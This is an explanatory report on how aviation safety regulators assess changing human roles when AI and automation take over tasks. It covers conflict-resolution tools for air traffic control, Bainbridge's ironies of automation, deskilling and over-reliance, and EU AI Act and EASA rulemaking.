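# How safety regulators plan for changing human roles when automation takes over tasks in high-risk industries

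## The jobs, the regulators and the known problems of automation

Automation is the use of a machine to do a task that a person used to do, whether the machine follows fixed rules or uses artificial intelligence (AI). In aviation, nuclear power, rail and shipping, where one error can kill many people, a company often needs a safety regulator's consent before it automates a task. The machine usually takes over only some of a job's tasks, and the person stays on to watch it, deal with whatever it cannot handle and step in when it fails. This changes the person's job, and the regulator has to judge whether people can do the new one. Aviation regulators, including the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the United States' Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), have published the most on how to make that judgment for AI.

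### Pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers

An airliner normally carries two pilots. One flies while the other monitors, works the radio and reads the checklists, and the captain has the final say on matters such as whether to divert. For most of a flight, the autopilot holds the aircraft's height, speed and course, while a flight management computer steers it along the planned route. At suitably equipped airports, the aircraft can land itself. The pilots remain in command and, as *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) points out, train to take over if an automatic landing fails. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) foresees AI systems that could help a busy crew decide whether to abandon an approach or head for another airport.

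Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, usually by at least 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically in high-level cruising airspace. A predicted breach of both minimums at once is a "conflict". Two controllers often share a block of airspace. The tactical controller talks to the aircraft, and the planning controller looks further ahead. Software already extrapolates flight paths and warns of conflicts. Even a tool that only warns can move work between controllers. AIN's *Eurocontrol upbeat over conflict resolution tool* (2007) described an early one that shifted part of the load from the tactical controller to the planner. The next step is software that also resolves conflicts. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a system planned for its Maastricht control centre that would propose the best solutions and, in some conditions such as night traffic, carry them out itself.

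The FAA's new AI tool, SMART, advises the traffic managers who route and schedule flights across the airspace, and a manager decides whether to take each recommendation, according to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix* (2026). Controllers still keep aircraft apart. The FAA launched SMART around Washington in September 2026. It had expanded the system nationwide by 11 November, according to Broderick's *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* (2026). The controllers' union told WWNO that it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so could not speak to its effect on the workforce (*Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026).

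Licensed maintenance engineers inspect aircraft, trace faults, replace parts and sign the release that lets an aircraft fly again. On some tasks, a mistake could directly endanger the flight. Fault tracing is the most automated of these tasks so far. Airbus's Airman system, which EASA cites as an example, monitors aircraft continuously, sends fault messages to the ground and ranks troubleshooting steps by likelihood of success. The engineer still does the physical work and signs the release, but starts from the system's ranked list.

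### The regulator's four levers

A regulator can certify the product, approve the organisation that uses it, license the person who works with it, and oversee operations once the system is in service. In the European Union, EASA and national authorities divide these powers between them. In the United States, the FAA holds all of them and also runs air traffic control, so it is both the regulator and the deployer (the organisation that puts a system into use) of a tool like SMART.

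A tool that proposes conflict resolutions to a controller shows how one change affects all four levers. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes one from AWARE, a European research project. Its detection module compares the predicted paths of each pair of aircraft up to 15 minutes ahead. When it finds a conflict, a resolution module calculates possible manoeuvres for either aircraft and uses the detection module to check that each one removes the conflict without creating another. Because the controller needs time to read a proposal and the pilot needs time to act on it, the software tests each manoeuvre as if flown immediately, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds. A manoeuvre counts as conflict-free only if it stays clear in all three cases. After 30 seconds the proposal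 expires and the software calculates again.

The controller can use this tool in two modes. In advisory mode, the controller uses the proposals as support and makes every decision. In execution mode, the AI assistant displays its manoeuvre for a set period, 30 seconds in the experiments, and then carries it out, while responsibility formally stays with the controller. Both modes fall within Level 2 on EASA's scale of AI Levels, which runs from background information at 0 to advanced automation at 3. The researchers describe execution mode in one place as acting after a notice period and in another as acting once the controller accepts. If a busy controller gives no answer, the assistant would carry out the manoeuvre under the first description but not under the second. A regulator would want this settled first.

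To certify the product, a regulator would check how often the tool misses a real conflict or reports a false one. Both rates depend on the quality of the predicted flight paths, and Pérez-Castán and colleagues leave specific targets for later work. Certification gives regulators less control than an outsider might expect. Cindy Hendrikse, an aviation-law researcher and former air traffic services officer, wrote on allAfrica in August 2026 that no explicit international standard requires national regulators to certify automated air traffic control systems, and that South Africa does not certify them.

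Approval of the organisation covers how the service provider uses the tool: which of the two controllers reads the proposals, when execution mode is allowed, and what happens if the software stops mid-shift. AIN noted that a lighter load on the tactical controller could become extra capacity. If a provider uses that capacity for more flights, a stoppage is harder to manage because the controller is left with more traffic than anyone handled before the tool was introduced.

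The licence is supposed to show that the controller can do the job, which now includes judging a machine's proposal in under half a minute as well as separating traffic unaided. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA expects applicants to identify the new skills by comparing past working practice with the work the new system will require, and to assess which old skills are at risk.

Regulators need to detect unplanned changes in how people work. Most of the air traffic controllers Hendrikse surveyed, in seven countries and regions, reported using non-standard workarounds for the limits of their automated systems, and she links these workarounds to incidents in which aircraft came too close to each other. She also warns that authorities may lack the skills to notice when daily work departs from written procedures.

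Switching the AWARE tool from advisory to execution mode might take only one settings change, but it would still require new evidence about the product, new procedures, new training and different monitoring of operations.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of why this kind of change goes wrong is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from the flight deck.

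She begins with the designer, who may regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove that person from the system. The designer automates whatever can be specified in advance and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not think how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary set, and the operator often has little support in doing them. In practice, the operator must monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

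Operators need skill to take over from a machine, and that skill fades without use. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while novices overshoot and correct. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a novice again. By the time an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong already, and the situation calls for more skill than usual.

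People also find knowledge harder to recall when they rarely use it. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. The operator who steps in also lacks a current picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one up, but someone who must take over in seconds has to act on very little information.

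Bainbridge thought monitoring was worse, though it sounds easier. Laboratory studies had shown that even highly motivated people can effectively watch a display for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called monitoring an "impossible task" when a company has installed a computer because it makes decisions better and faster than a person. The person cannot check the decisions as the computer makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgment the computer was meant to replace.

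She concluded that the most reliable automation may need the largest spending on training, because operators who almost never have to step in get the least practice. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, simulator practice, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, since a controller that compensates for a fault without alerting the operator can hide it until it is too late. These problems are more pressing in an aircraft, which can't shut down safely in mid-flight as a plant sometimes can.

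The studies Bainbridge cites are mixed and don't prove that automation makes people worse at their jobs overall. In one, people performed better by hand on a single simple control task but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but more deeply in aircraft emergencies, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think. Bainbridge identifies a mechanism by which skills decay, but not how fast a given skill decays in a given job, which regulators need to know to set training intervals.

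*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the mechanism to current AI agents. It adds that people who start out with such tools may never develop the basic skills, which is what Bainbridge worried would happen to a later generation.

### Deskilling, over-reliance and unclear responsibility

Bainbridge's argument runs together several problems that a regulator has to treat separately, because the remedies differ.

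Deskilling is losing a skill because automation has removed the chances to practise it. If the conflict tool fails, for example, a controller who has not solved a conflict unaided for months may give the right instruction too late to prevent an accident.

Over-reliance is depending on a system so much that one can no longer oversee it effectively. EASA accepts reliance on a system as long as the end user (the pilot, controller or other person working with it) can still oversee it. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output, or its lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. Over-reliance can cause an accident when the tool misses a conflict between aircraft and the controller, seeing no warning, does not look for one.

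Over-reliance on automation and loss of manual skill are separate problems. A fully skilled controller can over-rely on a new tool in the first week, and practice at manual control would not fix that. A controller who distrusts the tool and checks every proposal can still lose the ability to work without it. Controllers in Hendrikse's survey reported both problems. Her allAfrica article also cites a 69% rise in South African general aviation accidents in 2021–2022, but this is much weaker evidence. The year before was a pandemic year, and general aviation is mostly private and light aircraft, whose accidents are a poor measure of the effects of control-room software. The survey is useful as a record of what controllers perceive, but it did not measure their performance.

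Unclear responsibility is a fault in the arrangement between people and machines, and it can arise even when everyone is competent and alert. Responsibility is the duty to perform or supervise a task, while accountability is having to answer for the outcome. If the duty is vague, an accident can happen because the controller believes the software is handling a conflict while the software is waiting for the controller to accept. Bainbridge anticipated this problem too, writing that people must know which tasks the computer is handling, or they will have the same trouble as a human team that never agreed who does what. Accountability can be unclear even when the duty is clear, as when a provider holds a controller to account for a manoeuvre that the controller had 30 seconds to assess. EASA's concept paper places parts of accountability outside the agency's remit.

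### What changes when the system has learned its behaviour

Most automation now in cockpits and control rooms follows rules that engineers wrote. The code may be complicated, but a specialist can trace why it did what it did, and a training department can teach pilots the conditions under which it will do something else. An AI-based system infers its outputs from data or encoded knowledge, so nobody has fully written out its behaviour in advance. The sharpest contrast comes from machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from examples. (The AWARE tool mixes the two. Its conflict calculations are conventional, and the assistant that feeds and presents them is AI-based.)

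EASA explains that a trained model with fixed settings can be strictly deterministic and still be unpredictable in practice, because its response to a new input depends on how that input relates to the model's training data. A difference in the input too small for a person to notice may change the output. A pilot can learn the listed conditions under which an autopilot disconnects, but the supervisor of a learned system cannot rely on such a list, because it may be incomplete and the system may get cases wrong that look easy to a person.

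*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* argues that no amount of theoretical training will let pilots follow such a system's calculations, so the system has to supply an explanation they can use. Bainbridge made a similar point in 1983, writing that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow. Even rule-based software often did not meet that requirement in real time, but engineers could at least study its rules afterwards and pass on what they found.

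The system can also go out of date without breaking. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, written while its AI rules were still proposals, EASA (2026) warned that these systems may be sensitive to model updates and to changes in operating context and data quality, and that people may trust them too much or too little. A controller who has spent a year learning when to trust the tool may find that a new version or a new traffic pattern has made some of that knowledge wrong.

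## Which rules apply and what regulators have proposed

An assessor who receives an application to use such a system must first sort the relevant texts into binding rules, proposals that may become binding, and guidance, which the applicant can follow or replace with another method. As of December 2026, nearly everything European regulators have written specifically about AI and human roles in aviation is a proposal or guidance. The binding law is older, and most of it does not mention AI.

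### Aviation law that already applies

EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742*, the one-page document that sets out the agency's work on AI rules, gives a good overview of that older law. It lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA intends to amend. These include rules on the certification and upkeep of aircraft, air operations, the licensing of pilots and controllers, air traffic services, drones, aerodromes and ground handling.

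The regulations on that list that are in force already apply to AI-based systems, even before any amendment. For example, an air traffic service provider in the EU must assess the safety of any change to its "functional system", a legal term that covers staff and procedures as well as equipment. A provider that switched the AWARE conflict tool from advisory to execution mode would need such an assessment. But the regulation does not state how much reliance on the tool is too much, or how quickly controllers will lose the skill of resolving conflicts unaided.

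When an aircraft design has a novel feature that the certification rules did not foresee, EASA can write a special condition, a binding requirement for that project alone. EASA was already applying its AI concept papers to certification projects in this way when it published its roadmap in 2023. *MAB Minutes of the Meeting* (2025), which records a meeting of EASA's advisory body of member states on 4 and 5 November 2025, reports that the agency was still issuing special conditions for current AI technologies. Parts of a concept paper can therefore bind a particular manufacturer even though the paper is not binding in general. The assessor needs to check the project's own certification documents before treating the concept papers as optional.

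### How the AI Act reaches aviation

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These requirements, in Chapter III, Section 2, cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight (Article 14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A company that sells a high-risk AI system for a medical device has to meet them directly, but a company that sells one for an airliner does not.

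The difference comes from Annex I, which lists the EU's product-safety laws in two sections. High-risk systems in products under Section A must meet both the AI Act's requirements and the product's own safety law. Section B covers sectors with their own established approval systems, including aviation, rail and marine equipment. For high-risk systems in those products, the only articles of the Act that apply are the one that classifies them as high-risk, a new one on testing in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws.

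For aviation, Article 108 of the AI Act amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law. It adds a paragraph to several articles that empower the European Commission to make detailed rules. When the Commission uses these powers to make rules on AI systems that are safety components, the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act "shall be taken into account" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 108*). The Commission therefore has to consider Article 14 when it makes the aviation rule, and EASA does most of the drafting. The maker of a conflict tool and the service provider that buys it have to obey the aviation rule, which aviation authorities enforce, rather than Article 14 itself.

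Only Section 2 of the chapter carries over by this route, and it is mainly about how a developer builds the system. Section 3 sets out the duties of deployers, including the duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those duties do not apply to an airline by this route. Nor does the Act's general duty on AI literacy, which EU lawmakers softened in July 2026. Companies now have to "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, without guaranteeing any particular level of it. If a regulator wants an airline to train its pilots to oversee an AI system, the requirement will have to come from aviation law.

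Machinery, such as forklifts and industrial robots, has a stricter version of the same arrangement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026. In exchange, the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law that provide protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. It must also carry over duties on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. For aviation, the Commission only has to take Section 2 into account, and it has no deadline. Part of this difference is reasonable because aviation already has mandatory incident reporting and continuing oversight of designs in service, but that does not explain the missing deadline.

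### The July 2026 changes

The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's dates. The requirements for high-risk systems in products under Annex I now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before, because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late, as were the national bodies that would check them. Articles 102 to 110 were brought forward and have applied since 27 July 2026, the day the Omnibus took effect. They include Article 108, so the Commission's duty to take the high-risk requirements into account in aviation already applies.

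Most coverage of the Omnibus missed its most important change for human roles. Article 108 originally covered the Commission's powers to make rules on airworthiness, drones, and air traffic management and air navigation services. The Omnibus added the same paragraph to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation, which deal with aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Its preamble calls this a technical correction, and the European Parliament research service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls the aviation amendments "minor". They are minor in legal form, but regulators use the rules on training, licensing and operations to make a pilot practise a skill or a controller prove one. Until July, Article 108 did not require the Commission to consider human oversight when it made rules about AI in those areas.

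EASA told member states in November 2025 that it was working with the Commission to extend Article 108, because other aviation domains might otherwise face the full AI Act. It gave the example of continuing airworthiness, the upkeep of aircraft in service, but none of the seven added articles deals with that. Assessors of maintenance software still have to work out whether the airworthiness articles in the original Article 108 are broad enough to cover it.

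### Whether a tool counts as a safety component

All of this applies only to AI systems that are safety components, a term the Omnibus also redefined. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. A system used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience does not qualify. The preamble leaves it to the provider, the company that develops the system, to determine the intended purpose, but the provider does not get to decide what a failure would do.

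A conflict tool qualifies on its purpose alone, but cockpit decision aids are harder to classify. One example is FOR-DEC AI, from the company Kairós Aeroespacial, which helps a crew organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain. It was one of ten AI systems that EASA picked from 50 submissions as finalists in a competition in September 2026. The company says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker", according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A developer could present such a tool as user assistance with no safety function, and whether it qualifies would then depend on the failure test.

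The tool might rank an unsuitable airport first when a crew needs to divert. This error is harmless if the pilots compare the airports themselves and catch it, but it could be dangerous if they have got used to taking the first suggestion. So the legal classification may depend on how far pilots come to rely on the tool, which nobody knows until it has been in use for some time. The cautious course is to assume, when classifying the tool, that pilots will sometimes follow it without checking.

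In its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA covered software tools that airlines, maintenance companies and other approved organisations use in their own work. It proposed that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the organisation should have the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. This is a sensible way to limit qualification work, but when the check is a person reading the output, automation bias can lead that person to stop checking properly, even if the software and written procedure stay the same. An authority that grants an exemption because of a human check should ask for evidence that the check still happens a year later.

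### EASA's documents from 2023 to 2026

EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0*, published in May 2023, is a non-binding document that sets out the four AI Levels and an action plan for the guidance and rules that followed. The current phase, which EASA calls consolidation, runs from 2024 to 2027, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

On 6 March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI. It covers machine learning at Level 1, where the system assists a person, and Level 2, where the system can act automatically while a person oversees it. Issue 02 consists largely of numbered objectives for applicants, such as ET-02 on over-reliance and ET-08 on the skills that end users may lose. It is guidance and is still the latest issue that EASA has finalised.

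When EASA released Issue 02, it expected rulemaking task RMT.0742 to turn this guidance into "generic rules" on AI and acceptable means of compliance, which are non-binding methods that a regulator accepts as one way to meet a rule. The terms of reference divide the task into four parts. EASA would draft a general framework in response to the AI Act, write the acceptable means of compliance and guidance for it, adapt the regulations in the domains that Article 108 covers, and then adapt those in other domains, such as aerodromes.

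By November 2025, according to the minutes, EASA had cancelled "Part AI". Annexes to EU aviation regulations are called "Parts" (Part-IS, for instance, deals with information security), so Part AI would presumably have put AI requirements into binding law. EASA instead chose detailed specifications, which it issues itself, and described this to member states as "a soft law approach". It planned to follow them with changes to the regulations for each domain, made mostly through guidance material. It reasoned that aviation needs flexibility and proportionality, and that existing approval and oversight processes can cover much of what is needed.

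Because its specifications are soft law, EASA can revise them without waiting for the Commission to amend a regulation, which matters when the technology changes every few months. An applicant with a better method can also propose it. But soft law is weaker when an applicant resists. A regulator that wants to refuse approval because controllers will lose a skill has to base the refusal on a binding requirement, not on a specification alone. The existing requirements on training and safety assessment are broad enough to support some refusals, but their breadth also leaves the applicant a lot of room to argue.

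EASA published the draft specifications on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Trade publications tend to describe it in stronger terms than EASA used with member states. AVweb called it EASA's first proposed AI regulations, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* described technology-independent requirements for all aviation sectors. The proposal responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, so its scope includes human oversight. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers Level 1 and 2 AI-based systems that learn from data, and gives guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. AI assurance here means evidence that a system does what its developer claims.

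In the human factors part of its framework, EASA asks for a clear and workable role for the person. In its Asia-Pacific paper, EASA says this role includes training, responsibility, alerts, and the ability to override the system and recover from its errors. It adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. For the conflict tool, that would mean asking whether a controller can judge a proposed manoeuvre within 30 seconds when several aircraft need attention at once.

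The terms of reference commit EASA to building the new specifications on Issue 02, so ET-02 and ET-08 are part of the starting material, but the wording and weight of either may change. EASA's summary of the proposal on its consultation page mentions neither over-reliance nor loss of skill. For now, assessors should cite the two objectives as Issue 02 guidance and check the final specifications when they appear.

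Their timing is uncertain. EASA planned a three-month consultation, and comments closed in March 2026. On 10 September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to individual domains such as air operations and controller licensing. It had not appeared by September, and there was still no public sign of it in early December. Until it appears, the rules on who may fly, control traffic or release an aircraft contain no AI-specific amendments from this task.

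EASA has moved on to more autonomous systems. On 3 June 2026 it released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds two kinds of AI: reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from encoded knowledge. It also covers Level 3, advanced automation, where the person may supervise remotely or be "not present during the operation" (EASA, 2026). EASA describes the draft as the last concept paper under the 2023 roadmap, and on 5 December still listed it as a proposed issue.

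Assessors have final guidance and a draft specification, NPA 2025-07, for systems that assist or work with a person. For systems that run with nobody present, they have only draft guidance, and NPA 2025-07 does not cover them.

### Objections and EASA's replies

EASA has not yet answered the formal comments on NPA 2025-07, so the best record of criticisms and EASA's replies comes from the meeting in November 2025, a few days before the NPA was published. Spain worried about the workload for national authorities and the need to train inspectors in AI. EASA replied that it was focusing on design, not national authorities, though later expansions might require training. Austria pointed out that guidance for other domains, and for authorities in particular, was not yet on the roadmap, and asked what EASA expected authorities to do. EASA answered that they did not need to do anything until the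 EU agreed to extend Article 108. After that, EASA would work with them on a proposal, which might mean training their staff.

The EU agreed to an extension in July 2026, so EASA's answer to Austria largely no longer applies. The seven added articles brought in airlines, training schools and licence holders, which national authorities oversee. Spain's concern is stronger now than when Spain raised it. An inspector who has never seen a controller over-rely on a learned system will have trouble recognising the problem, and Hendrikse has raised a similar concern.

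Cyprus doubted whether rules on this timetable would still fit the technology by 2027. EASA replied that it was trying to speed up and that special conditions covered current AI in the meantime. That is a fair answer for aircraft systems, whose designs EASA certifies, but a weaker one for training and licensing. A special condition applies to a product, so it cannot set how often a controller practises without the tool.

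France asked about the scope of the AI Act and possible changes to the Basic Regulation. EASA replied that it wanted aviation-specific rules so that companies would not have to comply with the broader Act. This would simplify compliance, but whether it would keep protection equal depends on how much of Section 2 the final aviation rules contain.

Pilots' organisations want firmer limits. During the consultation, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) argued in a position paper, not a formal response, that AI must support pilots and not replace them. The paper, *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), calls for training that preserves core pilot skills and for humans to keep full control and accountability in all operations. Pilots have jobs at stake, but their point about skills holds regardless,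 since it follows from Bainbridge's. Their demand for full human control is harder to reconcile with EASA's plans, because Level 3 includes operations with no end user present. EASA would have to reject the demand or keep Level 3 away from the flights these pilots operate.

Other aviation workers share some of this concern. *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* reports how aviation professionals responded when EASA surveyed them in 2024 and 2025 about hypothetical uses of AI. Respondents stressed the need for regulation and oversight. Because the uses were hypothetical, the survey is better evidence of what respondents would accept than of what would go wrong.

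Outside aviation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) sharply criticise soft law in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, where they object to the Omnibus's treatment of machinery. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake does not engage and no record shows why. Manufacturers may rely on AI Act standards until the new machinery rules arrive, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. They also warn that narrowing the definition of a safety component further could remove systems such as AI-supported braking from the high-risk category. Under the July text, a system meant to prevent collisions clearly qualifies, so this warning concerns future amendments.

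Their argument about standards applies fairly well to EASA's specifications. Standards are easier to enforce in aviation than in a warehouse, because an airline cannot operate without approvals that the authority can refuse or withdraw. But the authority needs a legal requirement to justify refusing or withdrawing an approval, and the EU has not yet written one for loss of skill through AI.

The group that helped EASA develop the NPA included the FAA, Amazon, Thales, Boeing and the training company CAE, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. These organisations know the technology, and a proposal written without them would probably be unworkable. Several of them also sell aircraft, software or training, so they have a commercial interest in how much evidence EASA demands about the people who use their products. Comments from pilots, controllers and engineers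 are a useful check on that interest, so EASA's responses to them will be worth reading closely when they are published.

### The United States, the United Kingdom and ICAO

The FAA's main statement on AI is the safety assurance roadmap it published in 2024. The roadmap does not bind applicants, who must still meet the FAA's ordinary certification and operating rules. The FAA said it would work within those rules and introduce AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguished systems that finish learning before they enter service, which an authority can test in a fixed version, from systems that keep learning in use, which can change after approval.

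The FAA and EASA describe the relationship between people and AI differently. EASA uses the term "human-AI teaming" in its guidance for Level 2. In its roadmap, the FAA warns that treating AI as a person can blur who is responsible, and it prefers to treat AI as a tool that people are responsible for. Some of the difference is only in wording, since EASA also keeps a human overseeing the AI at Level 2. But a controller who thinks of the software as a teammate may be more likely to assume it is handling a conflict, which is how the accident described earlier under unclear responsibility would begin.

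The FAA also runs its own AI systems. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) cites a 2025 document that gives human factors guidance for integrating AI and machine learning into FAA systems. Such guidance applies to AI tools the FAA itself uses, such as SMART, and does not bind an airline that buys an AI system for its cockpits. The FAA's advice on loss of skill predates the AI debate. For more than a decade, the agency has encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand.

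The United Kingdom left the EASA system at the end of 2020, so neither the AI Act nor EASA's new specifications bind its regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority. The CAA has its own strategy for regulating AI, built on five principles that the British government set for all sectors. They are safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The accountability principle covers unclear responsibility. Over-reliance and loss of skill would have to come under safety, but that principle gives assessors no test for either. British regulators may need one fairly soon, because Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing AI for air traffic control.

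The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation body, sets standards that its member states put into their own law. A state that cannot comply must notify ICAO of the difference. ICAO's existing standards on licensing and safety management apply to operations that use AI, but ICAO has no AI-specific standard on the human role. Hendrikse found a similar gap in the certification of automated air traffic control. EASA's summary of the 2025 ICAO Assembly for its member states listed key resolutions on safety, navigation, the environment and cybersecurity.

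Authorities without their own AI rules can use EASA's Asia-Pacific paper as a practical substitute, though EASA said it did not expect others to copy its model unchanged. The paper advises them to find out where companies and the authorities themselves already use or propose AI in safety-related work. It also suggests setting up a group with operational, certification, legal and human factors expertise. Before discussing how to approve a system, the authority should have the applicant describe what the system is for, what its limits are and what the person will do. A small authority could start on all of this without new legislation.

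The table shows how each text deals with the three problems as of December 2026. "General" means that the text covers the subject but not the specific problem AI creates.

| Source | Loss of skill | Over-reliance | Unclear responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU aviation law in force | General rules on training and licensing | General rules on safety assessment | General duties of organisations and licence holders |
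| AI Act, through Article 108 | No specific requirement | Human oversight, which the Commission must take into account | No direct duty on airlines or service providers |
| EASA, Issue 02 | Guidance (ET-08) | Guidance (ET-02) | Guidance, with parts of accountability outside EASA's remit |
| EASA, NPA 2025-07 | General proposal on human factors | General proposal on human factors | General proposal on human factors and ethics |
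| FAA | Older guidance on manual flying | General human factors guidance for its own AI systems | Roadmap: people answer for AI as a tool |
| UK Civil Aviation Authority | General principle of safety | General principle of safety | Principle of accountability and governance |
| ICAO | General standards on licensing | General standards on safety management | No AI-specific standard |

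## Describing who does what before and after the change

To judge whether controllers will over-rely on a new tool, or lose a skill because of it, an assessor needs to know what they will do all day once it arrives. EASA expects the applicant to describe this in a concept of operations, a document that explains how people will use the system. Applicants know their machine well, so they can easily write many pages about it and only one line about the person, such as "the controller monitors the system", even though monitoring may be most of the new job.

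### From Fitts's list to four stages

Function allocation means deciding which tasks go to people, which go to machines and which they share. Its best-known early method comes from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control by the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues. The report listed people as better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and using judgment, and machines as better at responding quickly, repeating routine work, computing and doing many things at once. A designer could compare each task with the list and give it to the better performer.

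*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* points out that the list left most of the difficult thinking to people, and a later analysis found that the boundary between human and machine tasks had shifted or blurred. The paper proposes an update for AI, though AI is improving so quickly that any new list would soon be outdated. A second weakness is that the list treats each task as a single block. It assigns "resolve the conflict" to either the controller or the machine, although a service provider may want the machine to find the conflict and the controller to choose the manoeuvre.

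*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which EASA uses as a basis for its own scale, divides tasks more finely, into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For decisions, the paper uses a ten-step scale. At step 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At step 6, it acts unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. At step 10, it decides everything and ignores the person. Steps 5 and 6 match the two conflicting descriptions of the AWARE conflict tool's execution mode.

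The main criticism of this tradition is that moving a task from a person to a machine changes the rest of the job. Dekker and Woods (2002) made this criticism in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argued that automation creates new work for people and new ways to make errors, so a designer who reassigns tasks one at a time will miss much of the change.

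In many operations, for example, a second person has to cross-check certain decisions before anyone acts on them. EASA observes that this reduces errors and keeps the second person aware of what the first is doing. If software takes over the check, it may catch as many errors, but the second person no longer learns what the first is doing. A list of tasks would show that the check still happens but would not show this loss of awareness.

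The criticism is only partly fair to Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who told designers to evaluate each proposed division of tasks by its effects on workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. The criticism applies more to an applicant who only fills in the four stages. The stages describe a change well, as long as the assessor also looks at the tasks that supposedly stay the same.

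### Writing the description

The assessor first identifies the people involved. EASA asks applicants to list every end user who will interact with the system, along with their role, responsibilities and assumed training. People at the edge of the operation are easy to leave out, as EASA's own example of Proxima, a virtual co-pilot that would support a single pilot in a large airliner, shows. EASA writes that the air traffic controller's role would remain "strictly identical" to today's, but it also expects the controller to tell the pilot if the AI seems to be working improperly. That is a new task, and to do it a controller would need to know what a faulty virtual co-pilot sounds like over the radio.

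The applicant then names the goals that the person and the system work towards and breaks them down into tasks until only one of them is responsible for each task at any time. In EASA's example of a shared descent, the system manages speed with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and trim. The "before" description should record how people actually work rather than repeat the written procedures, since most of the controllers in Hendrikse's survey reported using workarounds. EASA also wants applicants to involve representatives of the end users from planning through to approval, which lets the assessor question them.

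For each task, the assessor then marks who senses, analyses, decides and acts, before and after the change. It helps to add who checks the result and how much time they have, because monitoring may take up most of the new job and would otherwise be left out.

The same before-and-after description is then needed for abnormal conditions and failures, and it has to specify how the system fails. EASA distinguishes a system that has stopped, one that is running but producing unsuitable output, and one that could work properly but is receiving unreliable information. A controller will probably notice the first. The other two may look like normal operation, so the description has to specify who would notice them and from what evidence.

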